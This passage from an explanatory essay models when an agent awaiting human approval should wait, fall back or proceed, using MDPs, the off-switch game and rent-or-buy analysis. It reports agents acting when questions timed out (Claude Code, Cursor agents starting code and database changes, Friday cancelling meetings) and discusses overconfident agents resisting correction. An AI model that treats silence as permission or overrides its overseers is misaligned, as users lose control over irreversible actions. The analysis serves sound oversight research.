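The same limit applied to questions that people answered at very different speeds. Users took about two days on average to say whether they wanted to give a talk, but five minutes to answer a question at their workstation. If replies are memoryless, as Scerri and colleagues assume in their calculations, the chance of an answer within five minutes is 63% at a workstation, 8% on a handheld device and 0.2% for a question about a talk. Waiting five minutes for an answer about a talk therefore made no practical difference, and Friday was in practice deciding alone.

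The quality of Friday's own judgement mattered too. In the researchers' model, asking and then deciding after five minutes does well if Friday's decision is about as good as the user's, but very badly if the user's is ten times better, as it could be for an important meeting. A longer limit would have helped only if the user was likely to reply during the extra time and the people in the meeting room could wait that long.

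The researchers replaced the decision trees with a Markov decision process (MDP), a model that lists the states a system can be in, the actions available in each, the chances of moving from one state to another and the reward for each move. A computer can solve it with repeated calculations like those in backward induction, producing a table that gives the best action for every state. In the version for meetings, the state included who had control of the decision, whether the user had responded, the user's location, the time until the meeting and any delays already made. Each meeting had 2,800 states, mostly because the model divided time into small steps.

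Under the table, Friday's deadline depended on the state. In one state Friday might ask, in the next wait, and in a third postpone the meeting by 15 minutes without asking again. If the user walked from her office to the meeting room, the state changed, and Friday's next action could change too. The rewards accounted for the value of the meeting with and without the user, the time other people spent waiting, the inconvenience of each postponement, and the bother of contacting the user, which was greater by phone than through a box on a screen.

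Users could also define parts of the region themselves. They could use a form to forbid certain actions in certain states, such as any rescheduling of a meeting to lunchtime, or any decision by Friday alone in the last five minutes before a meeting if colleagues had already heard about the user's plans. Forbidding Friday to act alone in a state meant it had to leave the decision to the user there. Combining the ten different constraints that users had entered eliminated 1,180 of 2,760 states, but the computer still had to choose among a very large number of possible policies for the rest.

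### Buying time

When an agent accepts a penalty to postpone its deadline, for instance by moving a meeting back 15 minutes, Scerri and colleagues call the move a D action (this D is unrelated to the D that stands for harm). If W(t) is the loss from leaving the decision unmade until time t, then after a postponement of d minutes, further losses build up as they would have d minutes earlier, following W(t − d). A meeting that was about to start is 15 minutes away again, so nobody is waiting in the room for the next few minutes.

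The agent in the database example could have an option of this kind. Suppose that when traffic picks up, it can pay 10 to redirect customers to a spare server. The delay cost then returns to 1 per hour until traffic picks up again, which happens at the same rate as before. Without this option, the agent falls back and gets 20 when the server turns busy. If it can redirect customers once, it pays 10 to return to a position worth 64, which leaves it with 54. This raises the value of the whole plan from 64 to 75.3, or to 81 if the agent can redirect customers every time traffic picks up. With only one redirect available, the most it should pay is 44, the difference between the value of the quiet position and that of the fallback.

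How much the extra time is worth depends on the reply rate.

| Mean reply time | Most the agent should pay to make the server quiet again, once |
|---|---|
| 50 hours | 7.4 |
| 10 hours | 44 |
| 1 hour | 10.5 |

An engineer who takes 50 hours to reply probably won't do so during the extra time. One who takes an hour will probably reply soon anyway, so the agent can keep holding even at 12 per hour. Scerri and colleagues found the same pattern in a model with exponentially growing waiting costs, where a D action was most valuable at intermediate reply rates.

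They also prove that no single number of D actions is right for every problem. A second postponement is usually worth less than the first and annoys people more. Their MDP ruled out a fourth by giving it an infinite cost. The Friday that postponed one meeting almost 50 times had evaluated each five-minute delay separately. An MDP adds up the costs of the whole sequence, so it chooses one long postponement over many short ones if the long one has a lower total cost.

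Making postponement less harmful can lead an agent to ask less. As the researchers increased the harm from rescheduling in the MDP, the number of states in which Friday asked the user first rose and then fell. Friday decided alone when rescheduling did little harm, because it could easily correct a mistake, and also when rescheduling did great harm, because it could be confident that it shouldn't reschedule. Friday asked in about the same number of states over a wide range of average reply times, but in far fewer once the average passed a certain threshold, which depended on how much bother it was to ask.

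### Values for six situations

Scerri and colleagues compared four plans in six situations. They calculated the values in the table from their model rather than measuring them in real meetings. They used the average reply times above, memoryless replies and a penalty for waiting that grows exponentially. The last column shows the MDP's policy.

| Meeting and user's location | Decide at once | Ask and wait indefinitely | Ask, then decide | Ask, postpone, then decide | Plan the MDP followed |
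|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 | Postpone twice, ask, postpone, decide |
| Small, away from the department | 14.8 | −6 × 10⁷ | 31.4 | 28.0 | Postpone twice, ask, decide |
| Small, at the meeting place | 14.8 | −2 × 10⁵ | 39.2 | 39.1 | Ask, decide |
| Large, in the office | 14.6 | −7 × 10¹² | 30.74 | 30.65 | Postpone twice, ask, decide |
| Large, away from the department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 | Postpone twice, ask, decide |
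| Large, at the meeting place | 14.5 | −7 × 10¹⁴ | 25.1 | 23.5 | Ask, decide |

The user was an active participant in the small meetings and a passive one in the large ones. Apart from the early postponements, the MDP's plan in each row has the highest value in the model or ties for it. Scerri and colleagues mention a slight discrepancy in the first row, but the printed figures agree. They attribute the early postponements to the MDP's more detailed representation of the situation. Postponing could allow time to find out where the user was going, whereas in the simpler model the user stayed put. The agreement between the two tests the programming more than the theory, because the MDP was built to implement the model.

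Asking and then deciding is the best plan or within 0.15 of it in all six rows. Friday would still have needed different deadlines, because each figure assumes that it takes the decision back at the best possible moment, and that moment differs from row to row. For a large meeting with the user away, asking first adds nothing to the 14.6 from deciding at once, so the best wait must be very short. With the user in the office, asking first more than doubles the value.

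A limit set when Friday asked would be enough to get these values, since in the model the user's location doesn't change and the only new information during the wait is that she hasn't replied yet. The table is therefore good evidence against using five minutes for everything, but it doesn't test whether a deadline should change during the wait. The argument for changing it is that users did move. When a user leaves her desk, her reply rate drops from 12 per hour to 1 per hour, and a limit suited to the first rate can be badly wrong for the second.

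### How the assistants did in use

Over seven months, the Fridays monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of the meetings were rescheduled or cancelled, and the Fridays usually made at least half of those changes on their own. Users sent each other very few emails to announce delays. Scerri and colleagues report that the Fridays never repeated the four failures after the MDP replaced the decision trees. They also report that the remaining errors were typically minor, such as handing a decision to the user a few minutes too early.

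The researchers compared one system before and after a change, and ran no controlled comparison in which some users kept the five-minute limit while others had the MDP. Daily use by several people began only once the MDP was in place, so the two versions also had different users and different amounts of practice. Some people also adapted to the agents by arriving a minute or two early in case their Friday decided they were late and postponed the meeting, which would have made Friday's decisions look better even if Friday had not improved. The researchers point out that users' feedback was too subjective to show whether a decision had been the best available.

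The MDP also changed several things at once. It accounted for the harm from a wrong cancellation, could postpone as well as decide, and responded to the user's location. Accounting for that harm would alone have made the director's meeting safer, and a postponement might have been enough for the weekly research meeting. We can't use the record to separate these effects from the benefit of a deadline that moved with the situation.

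### When a simple rule was enough

The situation hardly mattered when the group used the same system to choose the speaker for its research meetings by auction. Over several days, each user's Friday could bid by stating whether its user was able and willing to give the talk. An auctioneer agent had to decide how long to wait for more bids, or for the team leader to choose someone, before picking the speaker itself. It might miss a better candidate if it closed the auction early, but closing late left the speaker less time to prepare. Rescheduling the meeting was too disruptive to be a useful D action.

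The researchers used an MDP here too because one had worked for meetings. They then noticed that the auctions were all much alike. The meeting was the same each time, so delay did the same harm, and the differences between individual bidders largely cancelled out across the group. Their model predicts that a single strategy is enough when the harm from delay and the reply rates hardly vary between decisions. They wrote that strategy in three lines of code and ran it on the logs of three past auctions.

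| Auction | Bids received | Time remaining when the MDP closed it | Time remaining when the three-line rule would have closed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 July 2000 | 9 | 25% | 26% |
| 27 July 2000 | 7 | 14% | 20% |
| 3 August 2000 | 8 | 29% | 23% |

The largest difference is six percentage points, which is under six hours for an auction that opens four days before the talk. Scerri and colleagues attribute this difference to the MDP's quicker reaction to incoming bids. Three auctions are a small sample, and the comparison covers only closing times, not whether either method found better speakers.

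The three-line rule also depended partly on the situation. It used the number of bids to estimate how good the agent's own choice would be, so it closed the auction with nine bids earlier than the one with eight, and that one earlier than the one with seven. Bids affected the value of stopping, so the condition for a fixed timeout didn't hold, but the number of bids alone captured most of the information the 2,800-state approach would have used. An agent's designers can often find such a count by solving the full problem once and checking which observations change the decision.

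### Transfers of control in continuous time

If an MDP uses long time steps, the agent may miss the moment when it should act, but shortening them increases the number of states until the problem takes too long to solve. This trade-off was tolerable for meetings, where a few minutes seldom matter, but it is a serious problem in an emergency.

*RIAACT* (Schurr, Marecki and Tambe, 2008) presents a planner that works without time steps. For each state, it calculates a curve of each available action's expected value against the time left before a deadline. The agent chooses the action whose curve is highest at that moment, and switches when another curve crosses above it. An action's duration can follow any probability distribution, so the wait for a reply needn't be memoryless.

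The planner treats each team decision as being in one of seven states. In two of them, either the agents or the human has control. In four, one side has made a decision and the other has agreed or objected. In the last, the task is finished. The available actions are to transfer control, decide, carry out the decision, or try to resolve a disagreement. A decision has value only if the team carries it out before the deadline. Friday's designers had assumed that a user who replied was always right. Schurr and colleagues dropped that assumption because a commander who sees the whole disaster may not know what a particular fire crew is facing.

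In the first test, the agents averaged half a second per action, and the human averaged three seconds per decision, with a standard deviation of one second. If the human had control and more than 3.6 seconds remained, it was best to let the human decide. With less time, the human should hand the decision to the agents, who would decide faster but on average worse. If the agents had control, they should pass the decision to the human only if more than 3.9 seconds remained. The stopping region therefore depends on both the clock and the state, because the cutoff differs according to who has control.

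Disagreements took longer to sort out. When the time to resolve one averaged nine seconds with a standard deviation of five, it was worth trying to settle an objection to the agents' decision only if at least 14.8 seconds remained. The paper gives the value of a human decision as 6 if the agents agree with it and 7.5 if they object, which would make it pointless to resolve their objection. The 6 may be a misprint, since the paper elsewhere describes agreed decisions as more valuable.

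Schurr and colleagues then tested the planner in DEFACTO, a disaster simulation in which six fire-engine agents and a commander divide their efforts among several fires. They simulated the commander too, so they could run the experiment 50 times per setting. The commander had already made a decision and the agents objected to it, with a 50% chance that the objection was useful. The fires would spread out of control in 8.7 seconds. The planner chose between carrying out the disputed decision and trying to resolve the disagreement first. Schurr and colleagues compared it with two fixed policies, one that always accepted the commander's decision and one that always rejected it, and measured how many buildings the team saved, up to a maximum of ten.

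The planner saved more buildings than either alternative policy in all five settings. But neither alternative ever tried to resolve a disagreement, so the experiment mainly measures the benefit of having that option. Comparing the planner with a fixed time limit on resolving disagreements, or with a planner that used time steps, would have tested the continuous-time method more directly.

The planner's advantage shrank as disagreements took longer to resolve, but the average length was only part of the reason. Two of the settings had the same average of 12 seconds, well past the 8.7-second deadline. The chance of a disagreement ending before the deadline is about 29% when the standard deviation is six seconds, and about 5% when it is two. The planner's advantage was smallest in the setting with the two-second standard deviation, although it was still statistically significant.

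## Should the agent fall back or proceed when the wait ends?

In the database example, the agent normally ends an unsuccessful wait by leaving the old records alone, because deleting them without an answer is worth −55 and the fallback is worth 20. Those figures assume an action risk of 5%. At a general risk q, proceeding is worth

P = 100(1 − q) − 3000q = 100 − 3100q,

which is more than 20 only if q is below 80/3100, or about 2.6%. The 80 is what a correct deletion adds to the fallback, and the 3100 is the gap between a correct deletion and a wrong one. If a wrong deletion were worth −300 instead of −3000, the threshold would be 80/400, or 20%.

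If deleting the records would have been wrong when the agent asked for help, it is still wrong twelve hours later, unless the agent has since learned something about the risk.

### How the action risk changes the deadline

The action risk also affects how long the agent should wait. At a risk of 1%, proceeding is worth 69, so 69 becomes the stop value. Acting on the engineer's answer is worth 99.2, so the answer gain is 30.2. All of this gain comes from cases where she would prevent a wrong deletion (0.01 × 3020). With an 80% chance that she has seen the question, and an average reply time of five hours if she has, the best deadline drops from 12.1 hours to 3.6, and the agent deletes the records when that deadline passes.

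| Action risk | Value of proceeding | Answer gain | Best deadline | If no answer comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 84.5 | 15.1 | None | Proceed at once |
| 1% | 69 | 30.2 | 3.6 hours | Proceed |
| 2% | 38 | 60.4 | 10.4 hours | Proceed |
| 2.6% (the threshold) | 20 | 77.9 | 12.2 hours | Either |
| 5% | −55 | 76 | 12.1 hours | Fall back |
| 20% | −520 | 64 | 10.9 hours | Fall back |
| 50% | −1450 | 40 | 6.9 hours | Fall back |

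The engineer's answer is most valuable when the risk is at the threshold, where the agent would otherwise be indifferent between deleting and falling back. At much lower risks she will almost certainly say yes, and at much higher risks she will often say no, so her answer is less likely to change what the agent does. The agent should delete without waiting if the risk is below about 0.8%, and fall back at once if it is above about 69%.

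### What overconfidence does

Suppose the agent believes the risk is 1% when it is really 5%. It plans to wait 3.6 hours for an answer and then delete the records if none arrives, and it expects this plan to be worth about 70. In 59% of cases the question is still unanswered after 3.6 hours, and deleting the records then has an expected value of −55. Including the answered cases and the delay, the plan is actually worth about −4. An agent with the right estimate would get 51.

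The shorter wait accounts for 11 of the 55 lost, because an agent that waited only 3.6 hours but then fell back would get 40. The other 44 comes from deleting the records instead of falling back.

The opposite mistake, overestimating the risk, does less harm. If the true risk is 1% and the agent believes it is 5%, it waits 12.1 hours and then falls back. That plan is worth 53, which is 17 less than the best plan's 70.

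An overconfident agent may take a long time to learn from experience that its estimate is wrong. Under its policy, only about 3% of its questions are followed by a wrong deletion, because the engineer catches many of the other mistakes. The agent therefore has a better than even chance of asking 20 questions without a wrong deletion, and its record would then look like that of an agent whose estimate was right.

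An agent that can't tell whether the risk is 1% or 5% should average the two figures, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. If it gives the 5% figure more than about a 40% chance, the average is above the threshold and the agent should fall back.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a similar choice to find out when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot wants to do what is best for the person but is unsure how much a proposed action is worth to her. It can act without consulting her, switch itself off (which has a value of zero), or tell her its plan and wait. If it waits, she can switch it off or let it go ahead.

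A rational human who knows the value U of the action will stop the robot only if U is negative. By deferring, the robot therefore gets the benefit of the good actions and avoids the bad ones. Its gain over the better of the other two options is

Δ = min { Pr(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], Pr(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0] }.

Neither term can be negative, so deferring is never worse than acting or switching off. If the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, deferring is strictly better.

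In the database example, switching off corresponds to falling back, which is worth 20. Relative to that, a correct deletion gains 80 and a wrong one loses 3020. If the risk of a wrong deletion is 1%, the expected gain from deleting is 79.2 and the expected loss is 30.2. At 5%, they are 76 and 151. The answer gain is the smaller of the two figures, so it is 30.2 at 1% and 76 at 5%.

Waiting helps only if the human's choice is related to the value of the action. If lightning sometimes struck the switch, the robot would learn nothing from being switched off, and waiting for lightning would never be better than choosing the better of acting and stopping. A rule that treats silence as approval when a timer runs out is equally uninformative, because the timer runs out at the same moment whether the action is good or bad.

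Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also considered a human who makes mistakes, mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution, then

Δ = variance × responsiveness − |mean| × chance of a correction.

Responsiveness is the average rate at which the human becomes more likely to approve as the action gets better. A correction occurs when she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is unsure and the human's choices track the value of the action. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it at random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch, because the car is fairly sure what to do and the toddler has little idea.

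The same trade-off applies to the engineer. Suppose she is equally likely to answer wrongly whether the deletion is right or wrong. Ignoring delay, an agent that puts the risk at 5% should follow her answer as long as she is wrong less than about 33% of the time. At a risk of 1% the limit is about 28%, and at 0.1% it is under 4%. A very confident agent therefore has a reason to ignore anyone who isn't nearly perfect, and if its confidence is misplaced, it will ignore people who could have corrected it. *The Off-Switch Game* warns that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one ineffective.

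### A price on deferring

The game doesn't penalize the robot for waiting. According to *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), Freedman and Gleave showed in 2022 that the main results need this assumption. If there is a penalty for waiting, the robot should defer only if Δ exceeds the penalty. Any penalty, however small, will stop a sufficiently confident robot from deferring, even to a perfectly rational human.

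The agent's expected loss from waiting is the delay cost times the expected wait. If an answer is certain to come, the longest mean wait the agent can accept is 19 hours at a risk of 5%, about seven and a half hours at 1%, and 45 minutes at 0.1%. When the risk is 1% or 0.1%, the agent proceeds if it expects the engineer to take longer than that.

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) attaches the penalty to asking. In the main example, a warehouse robot plans to take an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is about to give way, which the floor operator can't see. Going ahead would do 840 of harm by the operator's standards, and asking carries a penalty of 100. The robot is unsure whether she has those standards. Asking is worthwhile for the two of them together if the chance that she does is above 100/840, or about 12%,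 and in this example it is 50%.

Yet the robot doesn't ask, because the operator would let the plan go ahead anyway and asking would waste 100. Before hearing from the robot, she thinks there is a 30% chance that the plan is dangerous, which still gives it an expected value of +49 for her. The problem disappears if both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a danger, because she would then take the question as a warning.

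### When the human doesn't know everything

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber and colleagues drop this assumption in an example about deleting files. A user's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only the user knows which. Her assistant has code that is equally likely to be written for either version, and only the assistant knows which.

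| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always defers, the user should approve only on version 2.0, and the average payoff is 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old code without asking and defers only on new code. This works because running old code on the wrong version does little harm, and the user can infer from any request that the code is new. So the best policy includes acting without permission, even though the user is perfectly rational.

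Garber and colleagues also prove that if either party can tell the other everything it has observed, the other can safely make the decision alone. To get a useful answer, an agent should therefore describe the evidence as well as the action. They found no such guarantee for partial improvements, and in some cases the assistant should defer less when the user knows more.

Other recent work finds further limits. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the human is only boundedly rational, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that even an uncertain robot may not defer, because it may not value learning or may not be sure it will learn what people really want. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes an objection by Carey that a robot with wrong beliefs about a person's values or rationality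 can resist correction even within this framework. The overconfident database agent is a similar case, except that its wrong belief is about the action.

### Keeping an irreversible choice open

An agent that compares 69 with 20 and deletes the records has left out a third option, which is to learn more first. Arrow and Fisher (1974) worked out the value of that option in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, which considers whether to develop wild land when nobody yet knows how valuable it will be if preserved. Because developers can still build on the land later but nobody can restore it once they have, preserving it for now has an extra value, which economists call quasi-option value. Henry described a similar "irreversibility effect" in the same year.

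Suppose the engineer is certain to reply in exactly one hour, and the action risk is 1%. Holding for the hour and following her answer is worth 99.2 − 4 = 95.2. If the agent held for the hour but learned nothing, it would then delete the records, which is worth 69 − 4 = 65. The quasi-option value is the difference, 30.2, which equals the answer gain. This value doesn't depend on risk aversion, since the calculation uses only averages.

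*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) relates this idea to later work by Dixit and Pindyck on companies that can postpone an irreversible investment until they know more about its returns. In both settings, an investment may be premature even if its expected value is positive.

OECD guidance on cost–benefit analysis lists three conditions for quasi-option value: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. The third matters most for an unanswered question. If the agent knows that nobody will reply and it can't learn about the risk any other way, the quasi-option value is zero and the agent again just compares 69 with 20. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to hold while there is a reasonable chance of learning something, but it doesn't by itself forbid the deletion afterwards.

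The fallback may also preserve a chance to learn, because somebody may check the records and finish the job if they are still there next month. If that prospect is worth 20, the fallback is worth 40 in total, and the threshold for proceeding drops from 2.6% to 60/3100, or 1.9%.

Some fallbacks are irreversible. The OECD points out that the costs of a policy can be as irreversible as the damage it is meant to prevent, for example when people spend money on equipment with only one use. Nobody can restore a cancelled meeting once the participants have gone home, so cancelling one, as an Electric Elves agent wrongly did, is less cautious than it can look. If the client accepts a partial database and closes the contract, the agent can't deliver the complete one later. In such cases falling back is as final as proceeding, and only holding keeps the choice open. The agent then has no reason to favour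 the fallback as the reversible option, and should directly compare the expected values of falling back and proceeding.

### Is silence permission?

One objection to the whole calculation is that the agent asked for permission and didn't get it. On this view, the engineer still has the right to decide while she is in a meeting, so the agent should not proceed however low the risk is. The action risk measures whether the deletion would do harm, not whether the agent is entitled to make it.

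The human in the off-switch game always sees the request, so if she leaves the switch alone, she has chosen to let the robot act. The game therefore doesn't settle whether an agent should proceed when a request goes unanswered. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends it to repeated decisions. In each one, the agent either acts or asks while the human either trusts it or oversees it. Both choose at the same time, since a person can't monitor every decision as it happens. If the agent asks while the human is trusting it, the proposed action goes ahead. Overman and Bayati trained two language models to play the two roles in tool-use tasks and report fewer safety violations. But if a program treated an absent person as a trusting one, the database agent would delete the records whenever the engineer had missed the question. With a 20% chance of a missed question and an action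 risk of 5%, this default loses 0.2 × 75 = 15 per question compared with falling back.

What silence means also depends on what the agent has said. Suppose it asks for a yes or a no, and the engineer takes ten hours on average to object and five to approve, because an objection needs checking. After 12 hours of silence, a risk of 2% has risen to 3.2%, which is above the threshold. Suppose instead that the agent announces it will delete the records unless she objects, and that she takes five hours on average to object. She need not reply if she approves, so silence is evidence that she does. After about five hours of silence, a risk of 5% falls to the threshold. The risk never falls below about 1%, because she may not have seen the announcement. The plan is also worth only about 11 at best, less than falling back at once, because every correct deletion has to wait until the time for objections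 has passed.

The dispute became a practical one in 2026 for users of Claude Code, which has a tool for asking the user a question mid-task. After an update, if the user didn't answer within 60 seconds, the model was instructed to "Proceed using your best judgment based on the context so far", according to the website nocode.tech, and the countdown was visible only for the last 20 seconds. The engineer in the example would answer within 60 seconds less than 0.3% of the time, so for her this timeout would be almost the same as not asking.

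Thariq, the member of the Claude Code team who maintains the tool, explained on the forum Hacker News that unanswered questions had been blocking long jobs. He apologised and said that users should have had to opt in, as they now do. He wrote that he had not meant the tool to be a safety gate, but some users had come to rely on it as one. But another user replied that they had left a job that should have run for hours, and came back to find that Claude had asked a question near the start and done nothing since.

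Users of Cursor, another coding program, have reported similar behaviour. In *While planning, agent questions timing out resulted in agent writing code*, a user describes an agent that was supposed only to plan, but started building and tried to change a database when its questions timed out. In *Agent bypassed a question screen and began modifying files*, a user returned from a phone call to find that the agent had apparently picked the option it recommended. The user was content with the choice but unhappy that the agent had made it. These are individual complaints, so they don't show how often this happens.

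Some developers make denial the default instead. The sample program in *what happens when nobody approves the agent* (2026) repeats its request and denies approval if the last attempt also times out. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, a catalogue of design decisions for programs that run AI agents, argues that such a program should never answer an approval request automatically, because even an automatic no answers for the person. If nobody was present when the task started, the program should immediately refuse anything that needs approval and tell the agent that this is because nobody is present. Otherwise, the agent might mistake a timeout for the engineer's refusal and conclude that she considers the records important.

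### What a ban does to the deadline

Suppose the agent may never delete the records without an answer. Falling back is then its only way to stop waiting, so the stop value is 20 at every risk. The ban has an effect only if the agent would otherwise have proceeded. In that case it lowers the stop value, which raises the answer gain and lengthens the wait.

| Action risk | Deadline without a ban | Deadline with a ban | Value without a ban | Value with a ban |
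|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Proceed at once | 12.4 hours | 84.5 | 53.8 |
| 1% | 3.6 hours | 12.4 hours | 70.3 | 53.5 |
| 2% | 10.4 hours | 12.3 hours | 58.0 | 52.9 |
| 5% | 12.1 hours | 12.1 hours | 51.1 | 51.1 |

The ban makes the deadline almost independent of the agent's estimate of the risk, so it protects against overconfidence. When the agent estimates the risk at 1%, the ban loses 17 if the estimate is right and saves 55 if the risk is really 5%. If a designer thinks that more than about 23% of the agent's 1% estimates should have been 5%, imposing the ban is better than letting the agent act on them.

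A ban on proceeding can cause a large loss if inaction also does harm. Suppose the client will leave unless the company delivers the complete database, which makes the fallback worth −500. At a risk of 5%, proceeding is worth −55, so it is now much better than falling back. Without a ban, the agent should wait 15.2 hours and then delete the records, a plan worth 13. With a ban, it should wait 23.5 hours and then fall back. The longer wait offsets only part of the loss from the ban, and this plan is worth −83.

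A designer could instead subtract a fixed penalty whenever the agent acts without permission. In the original example, a penalty of 80 works as a ban, because proceeding can't beat the fallback at any level of risk. But if the client is about to leave, the same penalty would still let the agent proceed at any risk below 17%. Someone who regards permission as a right will think that higher stakes shouldn't remove the need for it, while someone who regards it as a safeguard may find the exception reasonable.

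A common compromise is to bar only actions that are irreversible or that nobody has authorised. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) proposes that an agent pause for explicit approval before it makes a binding commitment or a high-impact change. The approval request should name the exact action. The organisation should define in its policy what counts as high impact and attach the rule to particular tools, so the agent doesn't have to guess from the wording of a request. This also prevents an overconfident agent from reasoning its way around the rule.

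The compromise avoids much of the loss that a general ban would cause. If the company has a tested backup, a wrong deletion might be worth −30 instead of −3000, and at a risk of 5% proceeding would be worth 93.5. Under a general ban, the agent would wait up to 12.1 hours and its plan would be worth 51. The compromise would let it proceed at once, provided that it had the authority to delete old records. The backup has to be tested beforehand, because an agent that only assumes it can undo a deletion is still relying on an uncertain estimate.

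The engineer can also authorize the agent in advance to go ahead if she hasn't answered by five o'clock and the backup is working. An agent that then proceeds is following her instruction. Users who turn on Claude Code's timeout themselves have given a broader permission of this kind, and its safety depends on how well they understand which questions it covers.

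## What changes if the fallback can be undone?

Until now, an agent that fell back gave up the chance to use the engineer's answer. A parked fallback leaves the request open, so the agent can resume the task if she replies. In the database example, the agent might switch all customers back to the old server, which would end most of the disruption, and keep its half-finished copy. Suppose that parking has a one-time cost of B = 10 and lowers the delay cost from 4 to 1 per hour, a saving of s = 3 per hour.

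The earlier comparison of stopping now with stopping an instant later also shows when to park. Holding for a very short time dt forgoes a saving of s dt. If the answer comes during that time, which has probability h dt, the agent never has to pay B. If it doesn't come, the agent parks and is in the same position as if it had parked at the start. The agent should therefore hold while

h(t) × B > s.

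The cut-off is 3/10, or 0.3 replies per hour. The gain from an answer doesn't appear in the rule because a parked agent can still get the answer.

If the engineer's reply time is memoryless and averages five hours (a reply rate of 0.2 per hour), the agent should park at once, because parking loses 10 but saves 15 on average. If her reply time averages two hours, parking would save only 6 on average, so the agent should hold until she answers.

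| Mean reply time | Fall back for good | Hold until answered | Park at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 20 | 88 | 84 |
| 5 hours | 20 | 76 | 81 |
| 30 hours | 20 | −24 | 56 |

Without parking, the agent would hold for any engineer who takes less than 19 hours on average to answer and give up on anyone slower. With parking, it holds only for those who average less than 3.3 hours, but it is still worth keeping the question open for an engineer who takes 30. When a fallback is reversible and has little downside, the best holding time can be zero, and the agent can still use the answer when it arrives.

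The earlier results on deadlines also apply to parking if B replaces the answer gain and s replaces the delay cost. In the company's log, the hourly reply rate fell from 50% to 30% and then to 20%, so the agent should hold for the first hour, can either hold or park in the second, and should be parked by the start of the third.

A parked question still needs a deadline if the engineer may never reply. If the chance that she has seen the question is 80%, as before, the reply rate starts at 0.16, so the agent should park at once. If each hour of delay lowers the payoff by only 1, it should then give up after 20 hours instead of 12, and its plan is worth 62 instead of 51.

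### Spinning and blocking

This problem arises in computing when a process waits for a lock, which lets only one process at a time use some shared data. The waiting process can spin, repeatedly checking the lock and wasting processor time. Or it can block, which frees the processor for other work but takes a fixed amount of processor time to save the process's state and restore it later. A blocked process still gets the lock when its turn comes.

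In *Waiting Algorithms for Synchronization in Large-Scale Multiprocessors*, Lim and Agarwal (1993) put the overhead of blocking at about 500 processor cycles on Alewife, a machine designed at MIT. They proved that with memoryless waits, a process should again either block at once or spin until the lock is free. It should block if the mean wait is longer than the overhead.

Results differ on whether blocking at once works well. Karlin, Li and colleagues (1991), in *Empirical Studies of Competitive Spinning for Shared-Memory Multiprocessors*, recorded lock waits in five parallel programs and found that always blocking did poorly against strategies that spin first. In simulations of Alewife, Lim and Agarwal found that always blocking was usually close to the best choice. They attribute the difference partly to Alewife's lower blocking overhead and partly to the longer waits in their programs.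 Both explanations fit the holding rule, since a lower B or a lower reply rate favours parking at once.

### When the reply times are unknown

An agent asking someone for the first time may know nothing about her reply rate. The standard model for this case is the ski rental problem, in which a skier can rent skis by the day or buy them once, and doesn't know how many days she will ski. Holding is like renting, and parking is like buying. The rent-or-buy rule is to hold until the extra delay cost equals B and then park. Here, that is after 10/3 ≈ 3.3 hours.

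We can judge the rule by comparing its cost with that of an agent that knew the reply time T in advance. Only the costs that depend on parking matter, which are 3 for each hour of holding and 10 for parking. The agent that knew T would hold until the reply if 3T is less than 10 and otherwise park at once, so its cost would be the smaller of 3T and 10.

- If the reply comes within 3.3 hours, the agent has only held. It pays 3T, the same as in hindsight.
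- If the reply comes later, the agent pays 10 for holding and 10 for parking, against 10 in hindsight.

The agent's cost is therefore at most twice the lowest cost possible in hindsight. Adding the remaining delay cost of 1 per hour to both brings their ratio closer to one.

No other fixed parking time has a better guarantee. Suppose the agent parks after x hours and the answer arrives a moment later. The agent's total cost is 3x + 10, but with hindsight it could have been the smaller of 3x and 10. That total is at least twice the smaller number, and exactly twice only when 3x equals 10, at about 3.3 hours. The total may be 13 instead of 3 if the agent parks after one hour, and 40 instead of 10 if it parks after ten.

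The factor of two comes from *Competitive snoopy caching* (Karlin, Manasse and colleagues, 1988), which studies computers in which several processors keep copies of the same data. A processor that changes the data can either keep updating the other copies or cancel them. If it cancels them, the system has to send the whole block of data again when another processor next needs it.

That cost arises only when somebody asks for the data, and an agent's parking cost may work the same way. Suppose parking costs nothing but resuming the job costs 10. If no answer ever comes, an agent with hindsight would have parked at once and lost nothing, but the actual agent has lost 10 by holding for 3.3 hours. No multiple of zero is as large as 10, so the guarantee fails. The agent still loses at most 10 more on each question than it would have with hindsight, but these losses add up if many questions go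 unanswered. The holding rule h × B > s doesn't change, because holding saves the 10 only if the reply comes during the hold, whether the 10 is charged at parking or at resuming.

The guarantee also doesn't limit the chance of harm. Suppose that leaving the move half finished carries a 0.1% chance per hour of a failure that loses 3000, and that parking removes this risk. The expected saving from parking doubles to 6 per hour, so under the rule the agent now parks after 1.7 hours. Holding that long still carries a risk of about 0.17%. If the failure happens, the agent loses 3000, whereas parking at the start would have cost 10. A designer who wants to keep the chance of harm below some level has to set that limit separately.

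### Parking at a random time

An agent can improve its average guarantee by choosing the parking time at random. Karlin, Manasse and colleagues, in *Competitive Randomized Algorithms for Non-Uniform Problems*, derived the best way to do this for spinning and blocking. To simplify the formulas, measure time in units of 3.3 hours and cost in units of 10. Let G(t) be the chance that the agent has parked by time t, and suppose the reply comes at t. If it comes slightly later, the agent's expected cost grows at the rate

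(1 − G) + G′,

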